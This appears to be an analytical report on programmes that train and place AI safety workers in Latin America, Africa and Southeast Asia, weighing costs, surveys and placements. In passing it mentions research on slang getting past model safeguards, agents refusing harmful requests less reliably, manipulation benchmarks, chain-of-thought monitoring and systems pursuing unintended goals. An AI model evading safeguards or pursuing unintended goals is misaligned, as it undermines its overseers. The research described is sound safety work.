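# Training and placing people for AI safety work in regions far from the leading AI developers

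## What distance from the leading AI developers means for safety work

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some people in the field use the term mainly for catastrophes that the most capable models might cause or help someone to cause, while others include discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mandated by the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, groups the risks of general-purpose AI under malicious use (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control over them) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered a year earlier, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability.

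Training for AI safety work usually follows one of two tracks. The technical track covers research on AI models, such as finding out why a model fails to follow an instruction or designing an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The governance track covers research or practical work on rules and institutions for AI.

Few organisations employ people to work on AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have their own safety teams. Some governments run an AI safety institute, which tests models and advises on their risks; Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Most of the other jobs are at universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and small testing groups such as Apollo Research. The whole field had perhaps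 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) lists 33 writers, whose affiliations give a fair idea of where people in the field work. Nearly all the writers name an institution in North America or Europe, and none names one in Africa, Latin America or Australia.

### What people far away lack

Distance from the leading AI developers is only partly geographic. Much of the literature uses the terms Global South or Global Majority, overlapping labels for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. Australia is rich and fits neither label, but researchers there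 still live far from the people who train the strongest models.

The Anthropic Fellows Program shows fairly concretely what being close is worth. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually paid and mentored, in which the participant completes a project. For its cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic offered four months of direct mentorship from its own researchers, a desk in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $3,850 a week, and about $15,000 a month for computing power, which comes to some $60,000 per fellow over the programme. More than 80 per cent of earlier fellows had produced a paper and more than 40 per cent had received a full-time job offer from the company. (Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* has a looser range for the offers, 25 to 50 per cent.)

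Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship needed no previous experience in the field, but they had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada during the programme and have permission to work there. Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many full-time staff. A strong candidate in Nairobi or Lima could therefore in principle get a visa for a full-time job there, but not for the fellowship that often leads to one.

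However, the programme's fellows work mostly with open-source models and with interfaces that any paying customer can use, which suggests that a good deal of technical safety research needs no privileged access. Researchers far from the leading developers instead lack mentors, nearby colleagues and computing budgets, all of which are hard to replace locally. Okolo and Raji describe universities without advanced computing resources, current curricula or specialised teachers, and organisations that cannot match the salaries of large technology companies abroad. Internet access is a more basic obstacle, since 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. African countries are also underrepresented at the main machine-learning conferences, where researchers meet future co-authors and employers.

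Funders are distant too. A handful of philanthropic organisations in the United States and Britain pay for much of the field. In Latin America, the main funder has been Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A programme that depends on a single grant can close when the grant-maker's priorities change.

Access to the models is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's new model Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to open its advanced cyber capabilities at first only to "a small group of alpha testers", and later to more defenders through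 a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published benchmark results for these capabilities came from the Daybreak Blue version. Someone with an ordinary account cannot check them, because the model refuses the requests.

The restriction has an obvious justification, and it does not depend on where a person lives. In another case, though, access did depend on nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later. OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to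 vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Developers have since widened access for defenders. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and internationally. The recipients in its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* are NATO, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. This list shows who the early recipients were, but the announcement is about European defence, so the absence of African or Latin American agencies is weak evidence that they are being left out.

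### The jobs that exist anyway

Some roles do not require living near a developer. They differ a great deal in which decisions they can reach.

| Role | Usual work | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent or university researcher | Finds faults in models, publishes methods and results | A developer's choice of tests or safeguards; what an expert panel accepts as established |
| Evaluator on contract | Tests a model for a developer, an AI safety institute or a large customer | Whether to release, delay or restrict a model; whether to buy it |
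| Policy analyst | Writes proposals and comments on draft laws | The wording of a law, a national strategy or a technical standard |
| Civil servant or regulator | Drafts rules, runs public purchasing, enforces the law | Conditions on what government buys; enforcement; funding for a national institute |
| Adviser to a delegation | Briefs diplomats before and during talks | A country's position and vote; the text of a declaration or treaty |
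| Local organiser | Runs courses, finds mentors, raises money | Who enters the field and in which track; government decisions only through other people |

Evaluators probably have the most direct influence on a frontier developer's decisions. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically tie capability test results to safeguards or a halt, so a test result can in principle stop a release. But Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks was still limited and that no standardised external audit existed. Developers tend to give the outside work that does exist to organisations they already know. For example, before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the British institute and several private groups spend thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards.

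Civil servants need no such invitation, but most of the companies they would like to influence are outside their jurisdiction. They are left with decisions about how AI is used, such as what a ministry buys or what a bank or hospital must report. Advisers to delegations work on the international rules instead, and demand for them has probably grown. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate of September 2026, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Mentioning AI in a speech takes little effort, though, and the count does not show how many of those delegations employ anyone who works on the subject.

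### Leave, build or adapt

People from distant regions who want to do safety work have joined institutions abroad, built separate capacity at home, or adapted the foreign agenda to local needs. Building capacity here means creating the skills, jobs, institutions and funding that let people in a region do safety work continuously, which takes more than running a course.

The argument for joining institutions abroad is that decisions about frontier models are made there and newcomers learn fastest there. A Brazilian or Kenyan researcher at a developer or a British think tank can also contribute knowledge of their home country that colleagues lack. But Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and they argue that this migration further weakens capacity in the places people leave, since each departure removes a possible teacher. Visa rules also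 keep many people from moving. The order of June 2026 raised a less familiar concern because it affected foreign staff who had already been hired.

Building AI capacity at home addresses the fear of being cut off. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Chan argues that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a country cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption, and that both companies and foreign governments can change the terms of access. Permanent local posts would also give trained people a reason to stay. But Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027, and Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy; he favours better governance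 and productive use of existing technology. Cost is a strong objection to a national frontier model but a much weaker one to an office of ten evaluators. Both are often called "sovereign AI", although owning a model does not give a country people who know how to test it.

Adapting the foreign agenda means keeping its methods and changing its questions. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil did this with MiJaBench, which tests in English and Portuguese whether a model refuses harmful requests equally reliably whichever minority group they target. In governance, Okolo and Raji describe how the African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some language with the European Union's AI Act but categorizes risks differently, with headings for environmental damage and for threats to African values. Adapting the agenda is attractive because local people have an advantage in this work.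 Bengio and colleagues note that researchers know too little about how risks vary between regions, and they name Asia, Africa and Latin America as places where this gap matters.

Adaptation can amount to little more than translation. Okolo and Raji report a concern that countries which follow European rules import provisions that do not suit their economies or their capacity to enforce them. The African Union's strategy is not binding. Even with a good local finding, researchers still have to persuade a company in California to change its model.

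The best strategy depends on whose decision a person hopes to change. For the few who can leave, moving abroad seems the best way to influence a developer's decision about release. Someone who stays, holds a post and is easy for officials to reach is more useful than a fellow in Berkeley when a ministry is deciding what to procure. People also combine the strategies, by training abroad and returning or by working at home under a foreign mentor.

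### From training to a changed decision

All of these programmes promise influence sooner or later, and five steps lie between a course and a changed decision:

1. A person completes training.
2. That person holds a relevant role.
3. Decision-makers consult the person.
4. Decision-makers use the person's work.
5. A decision changes because of it.

Decision influence is a traceable change in what a government, company, standards body or international body decided. In an invented example, Lucía, a lawyer in Asunción, finishes a twelve-week course on AI governance, and the telecoms regulator hires her. A parliamentary committee working on an AI bill asks for her opinion, and its report reproduces her paragraph on the duty to report serious incidents. Parliament then passes the bill with such a duty, which an earlier draft lacked, and the committee's minutes record that members added the clause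 because of her paragraph. Only this last event is decision influence.

Programmes mostly count the early steps, because these are easy to count. Graduates and papers are outputs, which a programme produces, while outcomes are what changes because of the programme. A placement, meaning a paid post or further programme that a participant enters after training, falls between the two. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, who must each get through four more steps to change a decision. If half get through each step, about six people change a decision. If one in ten does, the expected number is 0.01, which is effectively nobody. Both rates are made up, but a count of 100 graduates is equally consistent with either.

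People can also pass a step without the programme's help. Lucía might have got the job anyway. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme, is particularly hard to estimate for selective programmes because they pick the applicants who were most likely to succeed. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's earlier fellows received job offers, which is impressive, but they had first passed a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

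The later steps are also hard to establish. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and Australia all nominated members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts as consultation, the third step. But the panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the text, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Showing that a nominee's comment changed the text, and that the change affected a government's decision, would require separate evidence for each. Officials sometimes consult an expert as a courtesy, or cite a paper to support a decision they have already made.

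Civil servants who take a course already hold a role, so a programme that trains them can't count the second step as an achievement, and the interesting evidence begins at the third. Researchers who study policy influence have methods for tracing the last two steps, but few training programmes have used them.

The seven cases below come from Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and Australia, and range from a weekend event to a university centre. They were chosen for their variety and because they left records an outsider can examine. They are not a representative sample, because programmes that closed quietly or never published what became of their participants are likely to be missing, and those programmes may well have done worse.

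## Short programmes for newcomers: Condor Camp and the 2026 Global South AI Safety Hackathon

Condor Camp and the Global South AI Safety Hackathon both tried to interest newcomers in AI safety within a few days. Condor Camp took around twenty students at a time through a week of lectures, exercises and career advice. The hackathon gave teams in 17 cities, and others online, a weekend in June 2026 to write a short research report. Both programmes' organisers published detailed figures on costs and participants, but largely when asking for money, so their judgements of their own success call for some caution.

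### Condor Camp in Brazil

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who now manages research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, co-founded Condor Camp to give talented Brazilians the skills and contacts for work on AI governance. Its main known funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave $301,197 in June 2023 for a residential summer programme where Brazilian students would discuss existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The funder gave another $652,465 in 2024.

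The two grants total $953,662. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the field by a Brazilian researcher, estimates the grant-maker's total support for safety work in the region at roughly $800,000. Either that estimate is low or its author did not count all of the camp's money. Either way, Condor Camp received a large part of the money the region received.

Condor ran three camps for Brazilian university students. The third, held in Mexico City in February 2024, focused on AI safety. It offered classes on governance and on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), career panels and office hours with visiting specialists. Participants drafted projects to finish at home. They also attended a Latin American conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors fund much AI safety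 work.

The organisers recruited from a narrow pool. Seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to students at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's school of applied mathematics, according to *Condor Camp*, a news item from the university. All seven already held scholarships from the university's centre for mathematics and science, and students like these have good prospects even without a camp.

Condor Initiative, which organised the camp, also ran a ten-day deep learning bootcamp with ML4Good for people who could already code a little. *1 year update on impactRIO* lists the initiative among the backers of a student AI safety group that started in Rio de Janeiro in July 2023.

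Condor Camp followed up its second group of students after twelve months and its third after six, and 70 per cent replied. It reports that 47 per cent found the camp very helpful for their careers and 32 per cent shifted towards AI safety. A quarter were organising local communities, 23 per cent had done some research and 4 per cent held positions in the field. That 4 per cent is probably two people, because about 50 Brazilians attended in all if the first two camps were about as large as the third, and Condor gives two examples of positions, a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a fellow at SPAR. SPAR is a mentored research programme, so the fellowship is further training.

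Two students also wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and started a class on it at their university. The class may matter more than the survey results because it can teach people who never attended a camp.

Condor asked its third group how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without the camp, and 82 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is the right question, but participants are poorly placed to answer it. They cannot know how their year would have gone without the camp, and people who have enjoyed a week with new friends tend to judge the organisers generously.

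### Seven days in South Africa

In 2024 Condor Initiative took the camp to South Africa. It sought $25,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, and committed $50,000 of its own. The Manifund account of Condor's director, Carmen Csilla Medina, shows $656 in donations for the project, so Condor apparently covered nearly all of the camp's cost.

Condor planned to recruit at leading universities across Africa and to favour students new to AI safety, because those already set on the career would gain little from the week. The programme resembled the Brazilian one but had more time for exercises alongside the speakers and for short talks by the students. Afterwards, a Cape Town group now called AI Safety South Africa was to stay in touch with the graduates and push them to apply for openings within six to twelve months.

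The camp took place in November 2024 with 24 participants. Condor had budgeted about $70,000 and reported spending $61,004, but the items on its list add up to $66,436. These included $37,853 for venue and catering, $10,955 for travel, and $10,900 for local contractors and speakers. The camp cost $2,542 or $2,768 per participant, depending on which total is right.

The list does not include the $8,000 that Condor had planned to give students for projects after the camp. Condor had presented these grants as a safeguard against students becoming interested and then doing nothing. If it dropped them, the camp came in under budget partly because it delivered less than planned.

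Condor Camp reported the results mostly as percentages, which are converted here to numbers of people. Eight of the 24 applied for entry-level positions, such as fellowships at Anthropic and the training organisation Impact Academy. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Six worked on building the field locally. Four of them founded the first AI safety group at the University of the Witwatersrand, and the other two founded the first at Stellenbosch. Two people took part in evaluations for the British AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group.

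Passing a first screening means little unless we know how many other applicants pass it, and Condor reported no job or fellowship offers. A residence rule like the one for Anthropic's 2026 fellowships could have stopped even a successful applicant. The new university groups are probably the firmest result, because outsiders can check that they exist. The work for the British institute could be more important, but Condor gave no details of what the two people did.

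### A survey of about two dozen people

Condor asked participants before and after the week what stood between them and a career in AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, the number worried about their networks from 11 to 9, and the number unsure of their career path from 11 to 8. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10.

The first change, from 60 to 32 per cent, is a fall of 28 percentage points, which Condor wrongly describes as a "28% decrease". The number of people naming the barrier fell by almost half. The percentages also imply 25 respondents, because 15 is 60 per cent of 25, but the camp had 24 participants. Perhaps an organiser filled in the form, or someone dropped out after the first survey and Condor kept the old total.

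Participants also rated how the camp compared with similar experiences for talented students. Seven gave it three out of five, which Condor reports as 38.89 per cent, so only 18 people answered. At least six participants skipped this question, and they may well have been less enthusiastic than those who answered.

Numbers this small can change by chance. A net fall of seven could mean that seven people lost their worry about knowledge and nobody acquired it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. But the same net fall could mean that ten people lost the worry and three acquired it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time. The totals do not show which happened. The changes in networking and career worries involve two or three people and are too small to interpret.

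The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Students who spent a week reading about AI safety at home would probably feel better informed too, and anyone who applies to such a camp may already be moving towards the field. With 48 suitable applicants, Condor could have chosen 24 by lottery and asked all 48 the same questions a year later.

The rise in worries about funding is the most interesting result, since the organisers had no reason to want it. The most likely explanation is that students learned from a week of career advice how few paid openings there are. This suggests that by the end of the week many of them needed a paid position more than another course.

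### Two programmes close

Condor Camp no longer runs, and neither does the AI Futures Fellowship at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) advertised an eight-week programme in January and February 2024 for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Each fellow agreed a project with a mentor and normally wrote a research report, so people who had discovered the field at the week-long camp could go on to try the work at the fellowship.

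*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls them the region's two best-known programmes and reports that both have "wound down", without giving dates. Condor was still active in November 2024, so it closed after that. The only available explanation is that the field in Latin America was too thin to sustain them.

This is plausible but vague. Condor Camp depended on one large funder and could have ended when a grant ran out. Its small team may also have been a reason. When a colleague left during preparations for South Africa, Medina had to rely more on local partners. A third possibility is that the organisers concluded the camps were not worth their cost, which would be useful for others to know. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. Condor Camp, at least, received almost a million dollars in grants, so it is unlikely to have been entirely without money for most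 of its life.

### The June 2026 hackathon

Apart Research, which has about four full-time remote staff, uses hackathons to find talent. It picks promising teams for a four-to-six-week stage called the Studio, then selects again for a four-to-six-month Fellowship that aims at a published paper. By November 2025 it had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements. That is about one placement for every 170 participants. Apart regards this selectivity as a strength because it can spend its money on the people who do best. It also acknowledges that it used to collect little data on participants at local sites, so the true number of placements may be higher.

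The Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026 with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Teams had 48 hours to write four to eight pages on technical safety, AI security, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 reports from Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

For the Bengaluru site, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* promised that judges from safety organisations, universities and policy institutions in the region would review the work. The winning team would receive $1,000, and the best teams might be invited to the Fellowship. Teams can also enter through the Studio. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* gives invited teams about two weeks to polish their report into an article. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* explains that they then develop a research proposal,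 partly to test whether they suit the work.

### Bogotá

Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, organised the Bogotá site in six weeks while working full-time. He used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to build a website and to find and write to possible applicants. Gelves (2026) reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied for about 40 places. He chose among them by relying heavily on one extra question about what specific problem the applicant wanted to work on and how they would start. He accepted about 60 people, and 33 came on the Friday.

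Twenty-five of those 33 submitted work, in a total of 11 reports. The last day coincided with a national election, which kept some people away. Most participants had never done AI safety research, though Gelves had given preference to applicants who had already engaged with the subject.

Apart gave 13 recognitions across the whole event, four of them to projects from Bogotá. One of the two Bogotá prizes went to a team that assembled a dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones. The other went to a participant working alone, who looked for the steps in a model's reasoning that make its answer socially biased. Honourable mentions went to a study of why models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they act as agents, and to a test for bias in transitional justice, the legal process for crimes committed during an armed conflict. The drone and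 transitional justice projects drew on local knowledge that a fellow in Berkeley would struggle to match.

In a survey after the event, 14 of 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety, and nine were continuing their project or related work. Gelves himself advises taking the first figure "with a pinch of salt". Seventeen of the 33 attendees did not answer. If none of them was trying to move, the share would fall from 88 to 42 per cent, which would still be high for a weekend event. But trying to enter a field takes little effort, and the survey was too early to show who would succeed.

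Gelves acknowledges several problems. An inexperienced volunteer gave a weak opening talk that Gelves had been too busy to review, and attendance may have suffered. The best technical mentors were available only online. The internet connection was poor, and participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing. Other sites may have had more support. Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the announcement for the site in Da Nang, Vietnam, promised computing credits.

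### Mérida and Guadalajara

AI Safety México ran two hackathon sites at once after about three months of preparation. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) report in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* that there were 106 registrations and 65 attendees, with 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. The attendees submitted 19 projects. Most participants were students or in their first jobs, and none had published or done research on AI safety before.

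The organisers think the introductory talks they held in the preceding months improved the proposals. They also ran a three-hour practice session on the first day, which revealed that many participants expected to build a product. Mentors therefore had time to steer them towards research questions. Several teams tested how models cope with regional Spanish, including whether Mexican slang gets past their safeguards. Apart's Fellowship took on one project, which studied how a middle power could protect its sovereignty through AI regulation.

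### What the weekend cost

| | South African camp | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Attendees | 24 | 33 | 65 |
| Reported spending | $61,004 (items add up to $66,436) | about $3,430 | about $2,275 |
| Per attendee | $2,542 to $2,768 | $104 | $35 |
| Reports submitted | not applicable | 11 | 19 |
| Per report | not applicable | $312 | $120 |

The Mexican total in dollars is the published cost per head multiplied by 65. Much of the cost gap between the camp and the hackathon is because Condor paid for flights and eight nights' accommodation. Mexico was cheaper than Bogotá partly because universities and a state innovation centre lent the venues for free.

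Neither hackathon figure includes the organisers' unpaid labour. If Gelves worked 15 hours a week for six weeks, each of the six Mexican organisers worked five hours a week for 13 weeks, and their time was worth $20 an hour, Bogotá would have cost about $158 per attendee and Mexico about $155. The hours and the wage are guesses, but volunteer time could easily account for the whole difference between the two figures.

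Central costs add less per head. Apart estimates that an average hackathon costs it about $12,500, which would add $58 to each of the 216 reports, though this one, with 17 sites and several $1,000 prizes, may have cost more. Apart's later stages, which few participants reach, cost more per person, at about $1,000 for the Studio and about $5,000 for the Fellowship. Together these cost more than two places at the South African camp.

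### Prizes and rankings

Bogotá's prizes don't prove that its teams were the best, because Apart had divided the six prizes by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Gelves lists 45 projects from the seven Latin American sites, or 15 for each prize, and 32 from the five African sites, which had one prize between them. Online teams competed for the same prizes, which changes the exact odds, but a Bogotá team probably had a better chance of winning than an equally good one in Cape Town, where AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* brought teams together.

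Apart also ranked all 216 reports, which gives a better basis for comparison. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports reached the top fifth, compared with about two for an average site of that size. A site picked in advance would do this well by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The result is less surprising because Bogotá was picked afterwards as the best of 17 sites. The other 16 sites together placed 24 of their 118 reports in the top fifth, almost exactly one in five.

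It is less clear whether meeting in person helped. Some 87 reports came from outside the 17 cities. About 15 per cent of them reached the top fifth, somewhat below the rate at the sites, but they won four of the six prizes. If each region had its own judges, as the Bengaluru announcement suggests, differences in how strictly they marked could also have affected the ranking.

The Mexican reports did worse than average. Of the 19, one reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, whereas an average group would have had about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. (Gelves's list has only 14 projects from the two Mexican sites, possibly because some teams gave another location.) Montalvo and colleagues consider the result notable for beginners and conclude that prior experience mattered less than they had expected. If anything, the comparison with Bogotá suggests the opposite,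 because Gelves selected for some familiarity with the field. The weekend could still have been useful if the aim was to introduce students to the subject.

### Was organiser time the limit?

Gelves argues from Bogotá that the main constraint is the organiser's time, rather than talent or money. He notes that 179 people applied, newcomers wrote work that won recognition, and the cost was only $104 per person. He would like funding to do the organising full-time.

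He is partly right. Money for food and a house was clearly not the problem, and several of the failures he describes are typical of a tired person doing too much alone. His experience in the weeks after the event also supports his view. He has talked with participants individually, held a reunion and shared openings with them, all in his spare time, and he thinks their enthusiasm will exceed what a part-time volunteer can offer.

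But money can buy an organiser's time. The $104 figure is low because it leaves out that time, which Gelves says was scarce, so it cannot show that money was plentiful. His claim about talent holds only for beginners. He writes that Colombia's best technical safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad, and that he has yet to find an experienced co-director. Paying Gelves a salary would not produce more of these researchers or a co-director.

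Condor Camp doesn't fit his argument well, since it had a director and large grants and still closed. The South African students' growing worry about funding suggests that the number of paid places for graduates is also a limit. More organiser time would probably produce more and better events in Bogotá, but it is much less clear that it would put more people into AI safety jobs. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by paying organisers in a few cities for a year and comparing placements there with those in similar cities that have only volunteers. Gelves's model is the Buenos Aires hub, which keeps its members working between events.

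### How far along the five steps

Condor Camp has evidence that a handful of people reached the second step, a relevant role. In Brazil, one person worked as a research assistant at a British think tank. In South Africa, two people worked on evaluations for the British AI Security Institute. This was the closest either programme came to a body that makes or informs decisions about frontier models. If the institute used their results, that would count towards the fourth step, but Condor reported only that the two were "engaged" in the work. The new student groups mainly bring more people to the first step.

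The evidence for the hackathon covers the first step and, in Mexico, one project's entry into Apart's Fellowship, which is a placement in a further programme but not yet a job. Apart had not finished selecting teams from Bogotá for its later stages when Gelves wrote in July 2026. If participants were placed at the same rate as Apart's earlier ones, the 98 people at the Colombian and Mexican sites would produce about 0.6 placements in total.

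Both hackathon teams had some contact with government, but it did not amount to the third step. Gelves announced Alejandro Toro, a congressman and co-author of Colombia's bill on autonomous weapons, as a guest, but Toro cancelled. In Mexico the Jalisco state government supplied a judge, and Montalvo and colleagues report that it has "engaged with this work since". The third step requires officials to ask for advice, and officials who judge students' work are giving it. The drone dataset would be an obvious source for Toro's office to consult, and a citation in the bill's papers would be easy to trace.

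Apart's research has had more influence elsewhere. After it published a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in language models, the European Union's AI Office invited its then chief executive, Esben Kran, to give technical help with tests for manipulation. This was consultation, but with the head of an established organisation rather than a newcomer who had just spent a first weekend on the subject.

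The hackathon's participants have had less than four months to make further progress. Condor's South African students have had almost two years, which is long enough for some to have found jobs or given up, but Condor has only published results from soon after the camp.

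## Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub: a volunteer organisation and where its members find work

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) tries to take students from a first course to a job in the field. Eitan Sprejer, a physicist, and Luca De Leo, who had left a master's degree in computer science, founded it in 2024. It runs activities every week, unlike Condor Camp or a hackathon, so people who become interested have a way to continue. The hub depends on unpaid work and foreign grants, so Gelves, who takes it as his model, is being generous when he calls it "self-sustaining". Still, BAISH has better evidence of members finding jobs than Condor Camp or the hackathon sites do.

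### From a first course to a scholarship

Newcomers start with a 13-week course. According to BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, participants spend two to three hours a week on material from BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, and meet on Friday afternoons to discuss it. Nine sessions cover concepts, and four are for a small project that each participant does with a mentor. To earn a certificate, participants must attend seven of the nine concept sessions and finish the project.

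The next step is to reproduce other people's research. According to BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*, participants prepare for about three hours, then meet on Tuesday afternoons to discuss a recent safety paper and write code that repeats its method. Papers leave out many practical details, and trying to get the same result is a good way to learn which ones matter. Both activities begin at 2:30 p.m. on a weekday, which suits students but rules out most people with ordinary jobs.

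Members then enter research sprints, mainly Apart Research's hackathons, where they try to produce something of their own in a few days. BAISH's path ends with a scholarship called AISAR (AI Safety Argentina) and help finding work. Scholars do research in person for six months, 20 hours a week, on topics such as interpretability and evaluations. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a stipend of $600 a month, plus a computing budget. The stipend totals $3,600 over the six months, which is less than an Anthropic fellow receives in a week, though the Anthropic fellow works full-time. Six scholars took part in the first edition, in the second half of 2025, and the second has 15 places.

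BAISH says its community started AISAR, but elsewhere calls it a sister project, and other people lead it. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a grant of $77,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025, for a programme led by Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé at the University of Buenos Aires. Established researchers at the university were to mentor master's students and recent graduates. If the whole grant went on the first six scholars, each cost about $12,800. That is roughly five times what Condor's week in South Africa cost per person, but it paid for half a year of supervised research.

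AISAR also holds seminars with outside speakers. One covered Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA aimed at quantitative guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Another covered the theory of reward learning, including what happens when a system pursues a stated goal that differs from the one people intended.

### Who has published

BAISH lists seven works by people connected to it: three research papers, a master's thesis and three hackathon entries, two of which won prizes. One paper measures how well a person can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers. Another reports that models argue more persuasively in debates when they defend a position they already favour. The entry that won first prize in a hackathon describes four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligence and ten suggested amendments.

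This is a respectable record for a group of students and volunteers. But BAISH marks only three of the authors as its own, and two of them, the founders Sprejer and De Leo, account for six of the seven works. The seventh is Joaquín Machulsky's thesis. The list therefore shows that the founders publish, but it is much weaker evidence that the courses turn other students into researchers.

AISAR probably contributed to at least one paper, because Sprejer, one of its scholars, wrote the chain-of-thought paper with Arcuschin and others. BAISH does not credit any work to the other five scholars in AISAR's first edition. They finished within the past year, so they may still be writing.

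### Sixteen volunteers and four grants

Sixteen volunteers run the hub, each for a limited number of hours. BAISH lists four grants in its funding appeal, not counting the money for AISAR:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, Launch Round | $27,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, for courses in person | $15,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, University Group Organizer Fund | $12,500 |
| Kairos, Pathfinder Fellowship | $6,000 |
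| Total | $60,500 |

BAISH writes that its funding so far covers only day-to-day costs and that the contracts do not allow it to pay salaries. Its directors donated the money that pays a part-time operations lead and some community managers. The hub says it lacks senior people and people with enough time, and it wants a salary budget to hire both. It asks for either $27,000, which would pay for one and a half posts for six months at $3,000 per post per month, or $45,000, which would pay for two and a half. The largest grant in the table is also $27,000, so the smaller request may already have succeeded. With the larger sum, BAISH would hire someone to lead its governance work, including a planned think tank to advise local politicians.

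This supports Gelves's argument that organisers' time is the main constraint, but BAISH thinks that if the plan fails, it will most likely be because it could not find the right person, and it has only one candidate in mind. A salary would buy more hours, but it might not attract an experienced researcher to a two-year-old hub.

BAISH's figures for its reach are less informative. More than 250 people belong to its WhatsApp community, up from the 120 that BAISH's *From Curious to Contributing* once advertised. Monthly social events usually attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them new. That would bring at least 300 newcomers a year, more than the whole membership, so presumably many do not come back. Just over 80 people have taken BAISH's courses, which is a better measure of how many it has trained.

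### Five jobs

BAISH claims to have been "instrumental in placing" five members in full-time AI safety roles. The five include directors of the hub, who did not necessarily come through its courses, so its ratio of one placement for every 16 of its 80 course participants may overstate its advantage over Apart, which had one placement for every 170 hackathon participants. De Leo had been involved in AI safety since 2016, according to BAISH's *Our Team*, eight years before the hub existed. If he is one of the five, BAISH may have helped him find a job but did not bring him into the field.

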